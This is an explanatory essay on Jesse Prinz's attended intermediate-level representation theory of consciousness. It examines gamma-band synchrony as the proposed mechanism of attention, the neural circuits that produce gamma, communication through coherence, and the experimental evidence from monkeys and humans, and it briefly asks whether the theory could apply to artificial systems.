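# Gamma synchrony as the mechanism of attention, and whether Prinz's theory of consciousness can apply to artificial systems

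## What does Prinz say attention is, and where does gamma synchrony come in?

The attended intermediate-level representation (AIR) theory is an account of how consciousness arises in the brain. The American philosopher Jesse Prinz published a first version in 2000 and set out the full theory in his 2012 book, *The Conscious Brain*. He holds that a perception becomes conscious when attention makes it available to working memory, the short-term store whose contents people can report, think over and act on deliberately. He says brains do this through groups of nerve cells firing in step, at roughly 30 to 90 cycles a second, a range neuroscientists call the gamma band. Few theories of consciousness include such a definite mechanism, and it raises the awkward question of whether the theory can apply to computers, which have no nerve cells.

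Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or what it is like for a creature to be in a given state. *Artificial Consciousness* (Chin, 2018) takes this definition from the philosopher Ned Block and gives sensations, feelings and perceptions as the standard examples.

In *A Neurofunctional Theory of Consciousness*, Prinz (2005) divides the subject into a What Problem (what are people conscious of?), a Where Problem (where in the brain does consciousness arise?) and a How Problem (how do certain states come to be conscious?). He answers the first two with the intermediate level of perception and the third with attention.

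### The intermediate level

Vision scientists commonly describe seeing as a series of stages. In a 1982 book, David Marr distinguished three. The primal sketch records edges and local changes in brightness, the 2½-D sketch represents surfaces with their slant and distance from the viewer, and the 3-D model describes an object's shape independently of the viewer's position. In 1987, the linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed that conscious experience corresponds to the middle stage, and Prinz adopted this proposal.

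Prinz's case starts from introspection. People experience surfaces and shapes at particular distances and angles, not isolated edges or shapes seen from no angle. Kemmerer (2015), in *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, quotes Prinz as saying that however hard he tries, he sees only "a specific chair oriented in a particular way" and cannot say what an experience of chairness would be.

Prinz adds laboratory findings in *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?*, a short essay for the National Humanities Center, because introspection alone would be weak support. When two colours alternate fast enough, people see a single fused colour. Cells in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) still respond to the two colours separately, and the fusion appears only at the intermediate level. Activity in V1 also fails to explain why people do not notice their own blinks, whereas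 activity in V3, an intermediate-level area, explains it better. At the high end of the hierarchy, many cells respond in much the same way whatever an object's size, position or orientation, and some respond alike whether it faces left or right, even though the viewer sees all these differences. The areas in between, which anatomists label V2 to V7, assemble local features into whole objects and preserve the viewer's point of view.

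Evidence from brain damage gives some further support. People with damage to the front of the temporal lobes can lose the high-level knowledge needed to recognise famous faces but, as Kemmerer points out, they still have the visual experience of seeing faces.

The evidence is weaker outside vision and hearing. According to Christopher Mole's (2013) review of *The Conscious Brain*, Prinz's account of taste relies on where certain regions sit in an anatomical hierarchy, and Prinz admits that nobody knows much about what those regions represent. Mole also offers a counterexample from vision, a young man with schizophrenia who described what he saw as "literally made up of hundreds of pieces", which he had to put together before he could judge distances. What he experienced sounds too fragmentary to count as intermediate.

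Mole's solution is to read Prinz as using the intermediate level only to identify which representations normally become conscious, and attention to explain what makes them conscious. This reading seems safer, although Prinz does not always keep to it, and it makes the theory depend mostly on Prinz's account of attention.

### Why attention

A representation can influence behaviour and remain unconscious. In unilateral neglect, a disorder that follows damage to one side of the brain, patients fail to notice things on the opposite side of space. Mole retells a case that Prinz discusses, in which a patient looks at two pictures of a house, one with flames coming out of its left window. She can see no difference between them, but she consistently prefers the house that is not on fire. Her brain must represent the flames in some form. On Prinz's account, she is not conscious of them because she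 does not attend to them. The case does not establish how far up the visual hierarchy her brain processed the flames, so it needs support from other evidence.

In *Attention and consciousness*, De Brigard and Prinz (2010) draw on experiments by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock in which healthy volunteers compared the lengths of two crossing lines while a word or a shape appeared right where they were looking. Many volunteers failed to see the word or shape, an effect called inattentional blindness, and they often did no better than chance when asked to guess whether anything had been there. The chance-level guessing makes it harder to argue that they saw it and promptly forgot it. Volunteers did see some stimuli that captured their attention, such as their own name or a smiley face. De Brigard and Prinz take the failures as evidence that consciousness requires attention, and the exceptions as evidence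 that attention is sufficient for consciousness.

A well-known challenge to the claim that attention is sufficient for consciousness comes from G.Y., a man with blindsight. Damage to his primary visual cortex has left him without visual experience in part of his visual field, though he can still respond to some of what appears there. Robert Kentridge and colleagues flashed a cue in the blind region shortly before a target. When the cue correctly indicated where the target would appear, G.Y. responded faster and made fewer errors, so he seems to attend to something he does not experience.

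De Brigard and Prinz answer that G.Y. attends to a region of space, whereas their hypothesis concerns attention to the representation of a thing. They argue that his damaged cortex cannot form a good representation of the object for attention to act upon. The distinction is fair, but it narrows the theory, because attending to the right location is no longer enough. Mole notices a further problem with Prinz's suggestion, in his book, that G.Y. may have no intermediate-level representation of the target at all. This explains G.Y.'s lack of experience only if the intermediate level is itself an ingredient of consciousness, which is the more ambitious reading of the theory and the one that the case of the man with schizophrenia makes harder to defend.

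### Attention as the way into working memory

Prinz needs a definition of attention that does not mention experience. If "attention" simply meant whatever brings a stimulus to consciousness, the link between the two would be true by definition, and no experiment could find one without the other.

De Brigard and Prinz begin with examples of attention. People asked to attend may focus on an object, track it, scan a scene, or stay vigilant for something that has not happened yet. Attention can also be involuntary, as when a red dot pops out among blue ones. They acknowledge that these cases may have nothing in common, but hypothesize that in each one, information from the perceptual systems becomes available to working memory. On this view, search and pop-out are different ways of controlling the same mechanism. In the 2012 book, Prinz identifies attention with the processes that let information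 into working memory. He allows that anyone who prefers to use "attention" for something else can drop the word and keep the process.

Information can be available to working memory without being stored there. Someone who glimpses a tiny flash of light and thinks no more about it has still experienced it, although Kemmerer explains that the flash need not have entered working memory. Information enters working memory when the person notices what the thing is. Prinz requires only availability for consciousness, which separates him from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whose global neuronal workspace theory requires information to enter a brain-wide system of storage and broadcasting before it becomes conscious.

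The account therefore depends on what working memory is. Psychologists follow Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, who in 1974 described a short-term store that allows for "executive control". Mole questions what that phrase means. If the executive is a conscious person, the theory assumes the consciousness it is meant to explain. If executive control means only that a representation combines with beliefs and desires to guide a choice, then the neglect patient's representation of the unseen flames meets the definition, since it steers the patient towards the house that is not burning. Prinz associates executive control with reporting and deliberation, but he offers no criterion that would exclude the flames.

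Prinz's reply to an experiment by David Soto, Teemu Mäntylä and Juha Silvanto shows what he does instead. They showed people a tilted pattern, masked so that nobody saw it, and then a visible one. The participants guessed which way the second pattern was tilted relative to the first. The invisible tilt improved their guesses, and the experimenters concluded that working memory can hold information without consciousness.

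Prinz does not deny that the unseen pattern influenced a deliberate judgement, but he places the pattern in fragile visual short-term memory rather than working memory. Researchers distinguish the two stores because different physical and psychological interventions disrupt them. Prinz insists that the term working memory "names a specific psychological system", whose neural correlates scientists have studied at length, so a store does not count as working memory merely because it performs the same function. As Mole observes, this avoids the circularity by leaving part of the definition to neuroscience.

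### Three descriptions of one process

Prinz describes the process at three levels. Chin takes the first two, and the earlier version of the third, from papers Prinz published in 2003 and 2005.

| Level of description | What becomes conscious | What attention does | Where the information becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Perceptions from a particular vantage point | The person attends to something | Deliberation and deliberate control of action |
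| Computational | Intermediate-level representations | A filter passes some representations on to the next stage | A short-term store with executive abilities |
| Neural, 2003 and 2005 | Activity in perceptual centres of the temporal cortex | Attentional centres in the parietal cortex take part in the circuit | Working-memory centres in the frontal cortex |
| Neural, 2012 | Gamma vectorwaves in intermediate-level perceptual areas | The cells fire together in the gamma range | Working memory, as a specific neural and psychological system |

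Prinz means these as descriptions of a single process. When a person attends to a chair, a filter passes on an intermediate-level representation of it, and some activity in the person's cortex does the filtering. His account of that activity changed between 2003 and 2012.

### From a circuit to a rhythm

Interest in rhythmic brain activity predates Prinz's theory. In 1989 Charles Gray and Wolf Singer reported that cells in the visual cortex of cats fire rhythmically, at around 40 cycles a second or somewhat faster, when a suitable bar of light moves across the animal's view. That same year, they and their colleagues showed that cells millimetres apart can fire in step, most strongly when one long bar crosses the regions to which both respond. This suggested that the timing of the cells' firing might mark which signals belong to the same object.

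Francis Crick and Christof Koch turned this into a proposal about consciousness in 1990. They suggested that an attentional mechanism briefly binds the relevant cells by synchronizing their firing near 40 cycles a second, which puts information about an object into working memory. Their proposal therefore included attention, synchrony and short-term memory a decade before Prinz's first paper on the subject.

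Prinz adopted gamma synchrony gradually. Prinz (2000), in *A neurofunctional theory of visual consciousness*, adds attention to Jackendoff's hypothesis as a second requirement for consciousness. He presents the result as a middle way between functionalists, who define mental states by what they do and ignore the brain, and neural reductionists, who reject functionalism. His 2003 and 2005 papers describe the anatomy, a circuit from temporal to parietal to frontal cortex. By 2005 he was citing work on synchrony, including an experiment in which Pascal Fries and colleagues found that attention changes how strongly neurons synchronize.

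A circuit of this kind identifies the parts of the brain involved, but not what changes in the visual cells when they pass their signals on. De Brigard and Prinz offered neural synchrony as their "current best guess" about that change. On this proposal, inhibitory cells set a common pace, and sensory cells that fire together can send their signals forward. Two years later, the proposal had become part of the theory, under the name of gamma vectorwaves.

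Suppose someone watches a red square move to the left. Different populations of cells in the intermediate visual areas respond to its colour, its shape and its motion. Each population has its own pattern of activity, which can be written as a vector, a list with one number for each cell. When the viewer attends to the square, the activity of these populations begins to rise and fall together in a gamma rhythm. At 40 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 25 thousandths of a second, and within it each population keeps its own pattern of spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal). When the viewer attends to something else, the same populations may still respond to the square, but on Prinz's account they lack the shared gamma rhythm and the viewer does not experience the square.

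Prinz compares this to two radios playing different melodies while somebody turns both volumes up and down together. Each tune stays intact, and a listener also hears the two as parts of one larger pattern of sound. Similarly, Prinz's proposal requires synchrony only on the coarser timescale of the gamma cycle, and, as Kemmerer describes it, the finer patterns for each feature survive. If every cell fired the same spikes at the same instants, nothing would distinguish red from leftward.

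The rhythm therefore both ties the features of the square together and makes them available to working memory. The publisher's summary of the book, from which Closer to Truth quotes, likewise says that the change in the flow of information depends on synchronized firing, which also contributes to the unity of consciousness.

Early in the book, Prinz says that consciousness arises when and only when attention modulates intermediate-level representations. By page 293 he has replaced both terms with their neural counterparts, so that consciousness occurs if, and only if, "vectorwaves that realize intermediate-level representations fire in the gamma range" and "thereby" make their information available to working memory. The word "thereby" means that gamma firing must be how the information becomes available, so a rhythm that merely accompanied attention would not satisfy the thesis. It is a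 separate dispute whether gamma is also part of what consciousness is or only the way brains happen to produce it.

A machine with a camera could have one part that represents whole objects as they look from the camera's position, a filter that passes a few of these representations to a small short-term store, and a planning system that uses the store's contents to answer questions and choose what to do next. The computational description does not exclude such a machine, and the psychological description could also fit it if its planning counts as deliberation. The neural description, however, refers to neurons and a frequency band. An engineer can't just drop the neural description and keep the other two unchanged, because Prinz relied on neural facts to explain why the store in Soto's experiment was not working memory.

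## How does gamma synchrony arise, and how could it select one signal over another?

The gamma rhythm in Prinz's neural description comes from a loop between excitatory and inhibitory nerve cells, which sit side by side throughout the cortex. Excitatory cells make the cells they contact more likely to fire, and inhibitory cells make the cells they contact less likely to fire. When the excitatory cells receive strong enough input, the two kinds begin to fire in alternation.

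### The circuit

*Mechanisms of Gamma Oscillations* (Buzsáki and Wang, 2012) describes a cycle that produces gamma. A group of excitatory cells fires and drives nearby inhibitory cells, which fire about 5 milliseconds later. The most important of these inhibitory cells are basket cells, which act on or near the cell bodies of their targets, where inhibition synchronizes them especially well. Each basket cell contacts many excitatory cells, so it silences them together. As the inhibition wears off, the excitatory cells recover at about the same moment and fire again. At 40 cycles a second, the loop takes 25 milliseconds. The delays in the loop and the duration of the inhibition set the frequency, so the cells don't need an outside pacemaker.

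Experiments on mice support this picture. When researchers genetically weakened the excitatory signals reaching fast-firing inhibitory cells, the gamma rhythm shrank. Jessica Cardin and colleagues altered cells so that light would make them fire. Flashing the light 40 times a second produced a gamma rhythm when it drove the fast-firing inhibitory cells, but not when it drove the excitatory ones. At 8 flashes a second, driving the excitatory cells produced a rhythm at that slower rate, while driving the inhibitory cells did not.

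Inhibitory cells can also produce gamma without excitatory cells, by silencing one another and recovering together. According to *Common oscillatory mechanisms across multiple memory systems*, researchers generally doubt that this happens in an intact brain, where the two kinds of cell are always connected. Buzsáki and Wang are less sure. In part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, some inhibitory cells fire before the excitatory cells rather than after them, which suggests a mixture of the two mechanisms. Prinz's theory is compatible with either mechanism, since shared inhibition sets the rhythm in both.

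The word "rhythm" is a little misleading, though, because gamma comes in short bursts and its frequency varies. A single excitatory cell often fires irregularly and skips most of the cycles. For example, a cell that fires 5 times a second can take part in at most one in eight cycles of a 40-hertz rhythm. The regularity appears in the combined activity of many cells. Prinz's claim that cells fire in the gamma range is therefore plausible only for groups of cells, not for each cell.

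### Power, coherence and phase locking

An electrode placed among these cells picks up the local field potential, a voltage that reflects electrical currents in and around many cells at once. Researchers take three different measurements from such recordings and use the word "synchrony" for all three.

Gamma power is the strength of gamma-band voltage fluctuations at one place. Spike-field coherence measures how consistently cells fire at the same point in the local wave. Synchrony between areas is a stable timing relation between the waves, or the spikes, in two places.

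Power is the easiest of these to record and the weakest evidence for Prinz's theory. Spikes also contribute to the recorded voltage, so power can rise because cells fire more, even without a rhythm. Buzsáki and Wang complain that many studies fail to check for this, and ask for statistical tests showing that the activity is periodic. Even a real rhythm may not be local. *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health* points out that a single electrode can pick up gamma from several nearby sources, as well as gamma carried in by fibres from distant cells.

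A common measure of synchrony between two signals is the phase-locking value:

PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(iΔφ)|

N is the number of observations, and Δφ is the phase difference between the two signals at each observation. The expression exp(iΔφ) represents each difference as an arrow of length 1 pointing at that angle, and the formula gives the length of the average arrow. The value is 1 if the phase difference is always the same, because the arrows line up, and 0 if the differences spread evenly around the circle, because the arrows cancel. If half the differences are 0 degrees and half are 90 degrees, the value is about 0.71. Small samples inflate the value because a few random arrows rarely cancel completely. Two unrelated signals give about 0.18 on average from 25 independent observations and about 0.09 from 100.

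This formula does not include the strength of the waves. Suppose two areas produce strong gamma waves, one at 40 hertz and the other at 43. Their phase difference makes three full turns every second, so the phase-locking value over one second is 0, however high the power. Power can also rise and fall together in two areas without any phase locking. A slower brain rhythm may strengthen and weaken the gamma bursts in both areas at once, while the waves inside the bursts keep no fixed phase relation.

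Phase locking across long distances is also harder to find than gamma power. In 2012, Buzsáki and Wang judged that "solid evidence for coherent gamma oscillations in distant networks is scarce". Their best example was synchrony between matching areas in the two halves of the brain, which disappears when surgeons cut the fibres connecting them. Distance makes phase locking difficult because signals take time to travel, and a delay of a few milliseconds is a large part of a 25-millisecond gamma cycle.

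### Communication through coherence

The neuroscientist Pascal Fries proposed in 2005 that the gamma cycle could control which signals get through from one group of cells to another. He called this hypothesis communication through coherence, and *Rhythms for Cognition* (Fries, 2015) sets out a fuller version. The receiving group has its own loop of excitation and inhibition, so how easily it can be excited changes over the cycle. Spikes have a large effect if they arrive when the group is easy to excite and very little if they arrive during inhibition, even when the sending cells fire just as often and the connection is just as strong.

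A simple calculation shows how much timing could matter. In this example, two groups of cells each send 50 spikes a second to a receiver whose rhythm runs at 40 hertz. The receiver multiplies the effect of each spike by a gain of 1 + 0.8 cos φ, where φ is the phase of the receiver's cycle at which the spike arrives and 0 degrees is the moment of greatest excitability. The function is illustrative and does not come from measurements. Fries describes a shorter period of excitation and a longer period of inhibition than a cosine allows.

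| When the spikes arrive | Phase | Gain | Effect of 50 spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At peak excitability | 0° | 1.8 | 90 |
| 5 ms later | 72° | about 1.25 | about 62 |
| 6.25 ms later | 90° | 1 | 50 |
| 12.5 ms later | 180° | 0.2 | 10 |
| Spread evenly over the cycle | all | 1 on average | 50 |

If one input arrives at the peak and the other half a cycle later, their effects are 90 and 10, a ratio of 9 to 1, even though neither group has changed its firing rate. The hypothesis is attractive because brains have to switch between inputs within a fraction of a second, much faster than they could grow new connections, and a change of timing might be enough.

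The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. With 0.2 in place of 0.8, the effects are 60 and 40, and the receiver barely selects. The calculation also assumes that every spike arrives at exactly the same phase, but real spikes scatter. The phase-locking value between the spikes and the receiver's cycle, R, accounts for this scatter. The average gain becomes 1 + 0.8 R cos φ, where φ is now the average phase of arrival. With perfect locking, R is 1 and the ratio is 9 to 1. When R is 0.5, the effects are 70 and 30, and when R is 0.1, they are 54 and 46. A researcher can reliably detect locking of 0.1, given enough data, but in this model it would produce very little selection.

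The mechanism can work even though spikes take time to travel. Spikes that need 5 milliseconds to reach the next area still arrive at the best moment if the receiver's cycle runs 5 milliseconds behind the sender's. The phase-locking value is still 1, since the formula ignores the size of a constant lag. But a signal sent back from the receiver's peak arrives 10 milliseconds after the sender's peak, or 144 degrees into the sender's cycle, when 50 spikes have an effect of only about 18. A lag that helps signals going forward can therefore weaken those coming back. This fits the proposal in *Rhythms for Cognition* that gamma mostly carries influences up the visual hierarchy, while slower rhythms of 8 to 20 hertz mostly carry influences down it and control the gamma.

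The calculation leaves out how the receiver becomes aligned with one input rather than the other. Fries proposes that attention makes the cells representing the attended stimulus synchronize more strongly and at a slightly higher frequency. Their spikes then entrain the receiver, pulling its rhythm into step with their own. Each volley excites the receiver and the receiver's inhibitory cells respond, so spikes from the competing group tend to arrive too late.

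At least in the simple model, a difference in frequency only partly suppresses the competitor. If the attended input runs at 42 hertz and entrains the receiver while the competitor stays at 40, the competitor's spikes drift through the receiver's whole cycle twice a second. They meet high gain as often as low gain, so their average effect is 50. The receiver then favours the attended input by 90 to 50, much less than 90 to 10. To keep the competitor's effect at 10, something would have to hold it at the same frequency as the attended input and half a cycle out of phase. Longer inhibition than the cosine allows, as Fries describes, would also help.

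Fries's hypothesis assumes that attention has picked out a stimulus and explains how that choice takes effect. This suits Prinz reasonably well, since he separates the mechanism of attention from whatever controls it and needs gamma only for the mechanism. He would have a problem only if the control were sufficient for attention without gamma.

### Binding features together

Prinz also uses gamma to explain how the brain ties together the features of one object, which neuroscientists call binding by synchrony. Binding is easy to confuse with the selection of an input because both involve cells firing in step. But selection determines which signals affect the next group of cells, while binding determines which features belong to the same object.

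Suppose someone looks at a red square and a green circle. Separate populations of cells respond to red, green, squares and circles, and all four are active. The same four would be active if the person saw a red circle and a green square. The timing of the cells' firing could distinguish the two scenes, even though their firing rates cannot.

| Scene | Cells that fire at the start of each cycle | Cells that fire 12.5 ms later |
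|---|---|---|
| Red square and green circle | red, square | green, circle |
| Red circle and green square | red, circle | green, square |

A downstream cell that responds only when red spikes and square spikes arrive together would fire for the first scene but not the second. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, a review of theories about synchrony, mentions several proposals of this kind, including one in which waves of activity mark inputs from different places with different phases. The brain also has other ways of keeping the pairs apart. Some cells might respond to particular combinations, such as red squares, and cells that record location could show that red and square are in the same place. So the fact that people rarely mix up colours and shapes is not, by itself, evidence for binding by synchrony.

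A high phase-locking value does not show that two features are bound. In the first scene, the red cells and the green cells always fire half a cycle apart. Their phase difference never changes, so their phase-locking value is 1, the same as for the red cells and the square cells. The pairs differ in the direction of the average arrow, which is 0 degrees for red and square and 180 degrees for red and green, but the phase-locking value doesn't include that direction. Prinz's thesis that vectorwaves must fire in the gamma range doesn't specify a phase either, so he has to add a claim about timing within each cycle to bind red to the square and green to the circle.

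The scheme also requires the receiving cells to separate spikes that arrive 12.5 milliseconds apart, which may be difficult. In recordings from the hippocampus of rats exploring an open space, researchers could best predict when a cell would fire from the activity of other cells within a window of about 23 milliseconds. Buzsáki and Wang infer that a receiving cell responds to all the spikes that arrive within roughly one gamma cycle as a single event. If cells in the visual system behaved in the same way, they would combine the signals for the red square and the green circle. The cells representing the red square and those representing the green circle could instead fire in alternate cycles, so that each group fired every 50 milliseconds. Buzsáki and Wang allow for groups of cells alternating in this way.

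The two uses of gamma can also interfere with each other. A receiver with the gain function from the earlier calculation, aligned with the red and square cells, gives each of those populations an effect of 90 and each of the others an effect of 10. The phase difference that keeps the objects apart therefore shuts out the green circle almost completely. This suits Prinz's theory if the viewer attends only to the square, but a viewer who attends to both objects needs both to reach working memory, and they cannot both arrive at the peak. The problem would be solved if the objects took turns in successive cycles, or if separate groups of receiving cells were aligned to different phases. Prinz would need to say which of these happens. Experimental support for selection by gamma would not settle the matter, since well-timed signals could get through without anything marking which features belong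 together.

### Coherence as a by-product

According to communication through coherence, the timing relation between two areas is a cause of transmission. In *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication*, Schneider, Broggini and colleagues (2021) argue that coherence instead results from one area sending signals to another.

Their argument starts from what an electrode records. The local field potential largely reflects the signals arriving at cells, not only the spikes those cells produce. When cells in one area fire in a gamma rhythm, they cause currents in their own area and, through their long fibres, in the area that receives their output. An electrode in the second area therefore records a delayed copy of the first area's rhythm. The two recordings are coherent even if the receiving cells don't fire rhythmically and their excitability never changes.

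A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why this matters. In this example, the recording in the receiving area consists of the sender's wave multiplied by 0.3, the strength of the connection, plus unrelated activity with a gamma power of 1. Coherence, in its usual squared form, is the share of the receiver's gamma power that comes from the sender. When the sender's gamma power is 1, the share is 0.09 out of 1.09, or about 0.08. When the sender's power rises to 10, the share is 0.9 out of 1.9, or about 0.47. Coherence has risen almost sixfold, although the connection is the same and the receiver has no rhythmic gain. A researcher who saw only the coherence might well conclude that a gate had opened between the two areas.

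Schneider and colleagues found that they could predict coherence from the strength of the connection and the rhythmic activity of the sending area. They also silenced cells with light, and concluded that the coherence comes mainly from the arriving signals rather than from rhythmic firing in the receiving area. This is a serious challenge to any study that infers communication through coherence from field potentials alone, but less of one to studies that record the receiving cells' own spikes and show that these follow the sender's rhythm.

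Power and connections may not fully explain coherence between areas, because attention can increase it without changing the height of the gamma peak in V1. Attention also shifts the frequency of gamma in V1. Using computer models, Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023) found in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts* that a shift in the sender's frequency largely determined how much the coherence changed. So the by-product account can cover these cases, but only if it includes frequency shifts as well as power and connections.

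Vinck, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *Principles of large-scale neural interactions*, favour two alternatives to coherence as the mechanism that selects the attended signal. One is resonance, where a group of cells responds most strongly to inputs near a preferred frequency, much as a swing responds best to pushes at the right rate. The other is non-linear integration, where inputs have a combined effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a cell with a firing threshold may fire when ten spikes arrive together but not when the same ten are spread over a longer time. Vinck and colleagues suggest that gamma instead reflects a stable state in which cells can represent information efficiently for as long as the input lasts, while brief, irregular bursts carry unexpected information up the hierarchy.

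Coherence and transmission could also be correlated because they share a cause. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* models V1 and the next visual area, V2, with circuits in which each cell's response is scaled by the activity around it. This scaling makes the network resonate at certain frequencies, at which coherence between the areas is highest and activity in V1 best predicts activity in V2. In such a network, transmission would be greater at frequencies where coherence was greater, without either causing the other.

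This dispute matters for Prinz's theory because the theory gives gamma firing a causal role, but the theory does not depend on communication through coherence. The by-product account concerns coherence between areas, whereas Prinz's 2012 formula places the gamma rhythm within the intermediate-level visual areas. If cells there fire together, their spikes may push the next cells over their threshold more easily, whether or not those cells have a rhythm of their own. De Brigard and Prinz's earlier suggestion, that sensory cells which fire together can send their signals forward, requires only this effect. Prinz could therefore give up phase alignment between distant areas and keep gamma as a cause, but only if rhythmic firing within the visual areas affects which signals are passed on.

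Recordings of natural activity can't easily separate these possibilities, because attention may change the strength, frequency and timing of gamma all at once. A better test would shift the timing of the sender's spikes relative to the receiver's cycle while keeping the number of spikes and the strength of the rhythm fixed. In the simple model, communication through coherence predicts that the effect falls from 90 to 10 as the input moves from the peak to the trough, while the by-product account predicts little or no change. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* describes the evidence for Fries's hypothesis as circumstantial, with definitive causal evidence still missing. Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain* that too little testing, particularly at the scale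 of the whole brain, has held back agreement on how rhythms govern communication.

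## Does the evidence show that attention works by gamma synchrony?

Experiments on attention and gamma usually keep the picture on the screen the same and change only what the animal or person attends to. If the gamma rhythm changes too, it accompanies attention. Prinz needs stronger evidence because he says gamma firing is how attended information becomes available to working memory, and attention also changes other things in the brain, including how often cells fire.

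### Attention and gamma in monkeys

In 2001, Fries and colleagues published the experiment that Prinz later cited. They recorded from four electrodes in V4, one of Prinz's intermediate-level areas, in two macaque monkeys. While the monkey looked at a central spot, two striped patches appeared, one inside the recorded cells' receptive field (the part of the view to which those cells respond) and one outside it. The monkey earned a reward by releasing a bar when the white stripes of the target patch turned yellow. In half the trials the other patch changed in the same way, and the monkey had to ignore that change.

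When the monkey attended to the patch inside the receptive field, gamma-band spike-field coherence rose by a median of 19%. It rose in 167 pairs of recording sites and fell in 40. Coherence at low frequencies fell by 23%, and firing rates rose by 16%.

The rise in firing rates doesn't seem to explain the rise in gamma coherence, because the researchers used a measure that corrects for firing rate and field strength. The difference in gamma coherence also appeared first. Between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the patches appeared, gamma coherence was already 16% higher for the attended patch, while firing rates were the same. A lasting difference in firing rates began only after about 450 milliseconds.

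It's harder to say how much a 19% rise would help a signal get through. In the simple gain model, where 50 spikes have an effect of 50 if they arrive at random, a rise in phase locking from 0.1 to 0.119 increases the effect of well-timed spikes from 54 to about 55. A rise from 0.5 to 0.595 increases it from 70 to about 74. Fries and colleagues suggested that small changes in synchrony could produce large changes in firing at the next stage, because spikes have more effect together when they arrive within about 10 milliseconds of each other. This is plausible, but they could not check it because they recorded only from V4.

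The cells that responded to the ignored patch also fired with a gamma rhythm, although a weaker one. This is awkward for Prinz, whose formula treats gamma firing as either present or absent. He could answer that attention comes in degrees and that a monkey facing two bright patches attends a little to both. That seems reasonable, since the monkey presumably sees both. But if so, the experiment only compares more attention with less, and can't show what happens to gamma when there is no attention.

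In *High-frequency, long-range coupling between prefrontal and visual cortex during attention*, Gregoriou, Gotts and colleagues (2009) later looked for the source of the effect. They recorded from 262 sites in V4 and 292 in the frontal eye field, an area near the front of the brain that can influence V4. Two monkeys saw three striped patches, and the colour of a central spot indicated which one to watch. Attention raised gamma coherence in every comparison.

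| Signals compared | Rise in gamma coherence with attention |
|---|---|
| V4 spikes and V4 field | 14% |
| Frontal eye field spikes and frontal eye field field potential | 22% |
| V4 spikes and frontal eye field field potential | 26% |
| Frontal eye field spikes and V4 field potential | 37% |
| Field potentials in the two areas | 63% |
| Spikes in the two areas | 13% |

Coherence rose most, by 63%, between the field potentials of the two areas. This measure is also the most open to the objection that coherence is a by-product of one area sending signals to another. Coherence between the spikes of the two areas rose least, by 13%. Gregoriou and colleagues offer other explanations for the difference. Coherence between two spike trains tends to be low for statistical reasons, and the connections between the areas are patchy, whereas a field potential sums signals over a wider region. The 13%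 rise was statistically reliable, so the cells themselves took part in the coupling. However, the 63% rise does not measure how much more information passed between the areas.

The coupling was also specific to the attended location. Attention did not raise coherence between the two sites when their receptive fields did not overlap.

The two areas were out of step by 8 to 13 milliseconds, about the time a signal takes to travel between them and take effect. This is roughly half of a 20-millisecond cycle at 50 hertz. Shorter lags help signals going one way but weaken those coming back, and a half-cycle lag could solve this problem. If the lag is 10 milliseconds and signals take 10 milliseconds in each direction, a round trip takes exactly one cycle, and spikes from each area reach the other when it is most excitable. This would work less well at other frequencies or with unequal travel times.

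The order of events also bears on Prinz's theory. Attention changed firing rates in the frontal eye field 80 milliseconds after the cue. Gamma power rose at 100 milliseconds in V4 and at 120 in the frontal eye field, and V4 firing rates changed at 130. Gregoriou and colleagues therefore suggest that higher firing rates in the frontal eye field start the coupled rhythm, which may then help raise firing rates in V4. Prinz can accommodate this by treating the frontal eye field as part of what controls attention and the rhythm as the mechanism it controls. But he could not say that attention's first effect in the brain is a change in gamma.

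Communication through coherence is meant to explain what happens when two inputs compete for the same receiver, but neither experiment tested this situation. Bosman, Schoffelen and colleagues (2012), in *Attentional Stimulus Selection through Selective Synchronization between Monkey Visual Areas*, created it with two stimuli that activated separate sites in V1 but drove the same site in V4 equally strongly. When both stimuli were present, V4 synchronized mainly with the V1 site for the relevant one, at 60 to 80 hertz. The influence ran mostly from V1 to V4, as Fries's hypothesis predicts.

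The electrodes in that experiment lay on the surface of the brain and recorded fields, not the spikes of single cells. *Distinct feedforward and feedback pathways for cell-type specific attention effects* reports recordings from single cells, 311 in V1 and 397 in V4. Some of the V4 cells fired at a consistent point in V1's gamma cycle. Their average phase differed from that of the V1 cells by 1.51 radians, about a quarter of a cycle, or 4 milliseconds at 60 hertz. V4 cells can therefore lock to a rhythm in V1, but this doesn't show that attention selects signals by changing that locking.

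Evidence from people is less direct because researchers usually must record from outside the head. Siegel and colleagues used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, while eight people judged the direction of moving dots on one side of their view and ignored the other. According to *Brain Functional Connectivity Through Phase Coupling of Neuronal Oscillations*, attention raised phase coherence between brain regions at 35 to 100 hertz and lowered it at 5 to 35 hertz. This resembles the pattern in monkeys, although eight people is a small sample and the high-frequency range includes more than the gamma band.

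### Where gamma and attention come apart

In V1, by contrast, attention has been found to reduce gamma synchrony. Chalk, Herrero and colleagues (2010), in *Attention Reduces Stimulus-Driven Gamma Frequency Oscillations and Spike Field Coherence in V1*, trained macaques to detect a change in a stimulus. When the animals attended to the stimulus in the recorded cells' receptive field, gamma power and spike-field coherence both fell. Stimuli that strongly engaged inhibition produced the most gamma, so the researchers suggest that attention weakens the inhibition that cells receive from their surroundings, which reduces gamma. On this explanation, the change in V1 synchrony is a by-product and plays no causal role in attention.

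Defenders can point to V4, where Fries's and Gregoriou's teams found that attention increased gamma. *Spatial attention modulates visual gamma oscillations across the human ventral stream* says that studies of monkey V4 have consistently found this increase, but that the evidence from V1 is less clear. This difference fits Prinz's theory, because V1 is not part of his intermediate level. Gamma can also weaken within V1 while the V1 cells that respond to an attended stimulus synchronize better with V4.

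These replies show that the evidence doesn't directly contradict the theory, but the inhibition explanation is still a problem. If the strength of gamma in V1 depends on the balance of excitation and inhibition, the same may be true in V4. Attention could then shift the balance one way in V1 and the other way in V4, changing gamma in both areas even if gamma plays no part in how attention works. Stronger gamma in V4 would be evidence that attention had acted there, but not that it had acted through gamma.

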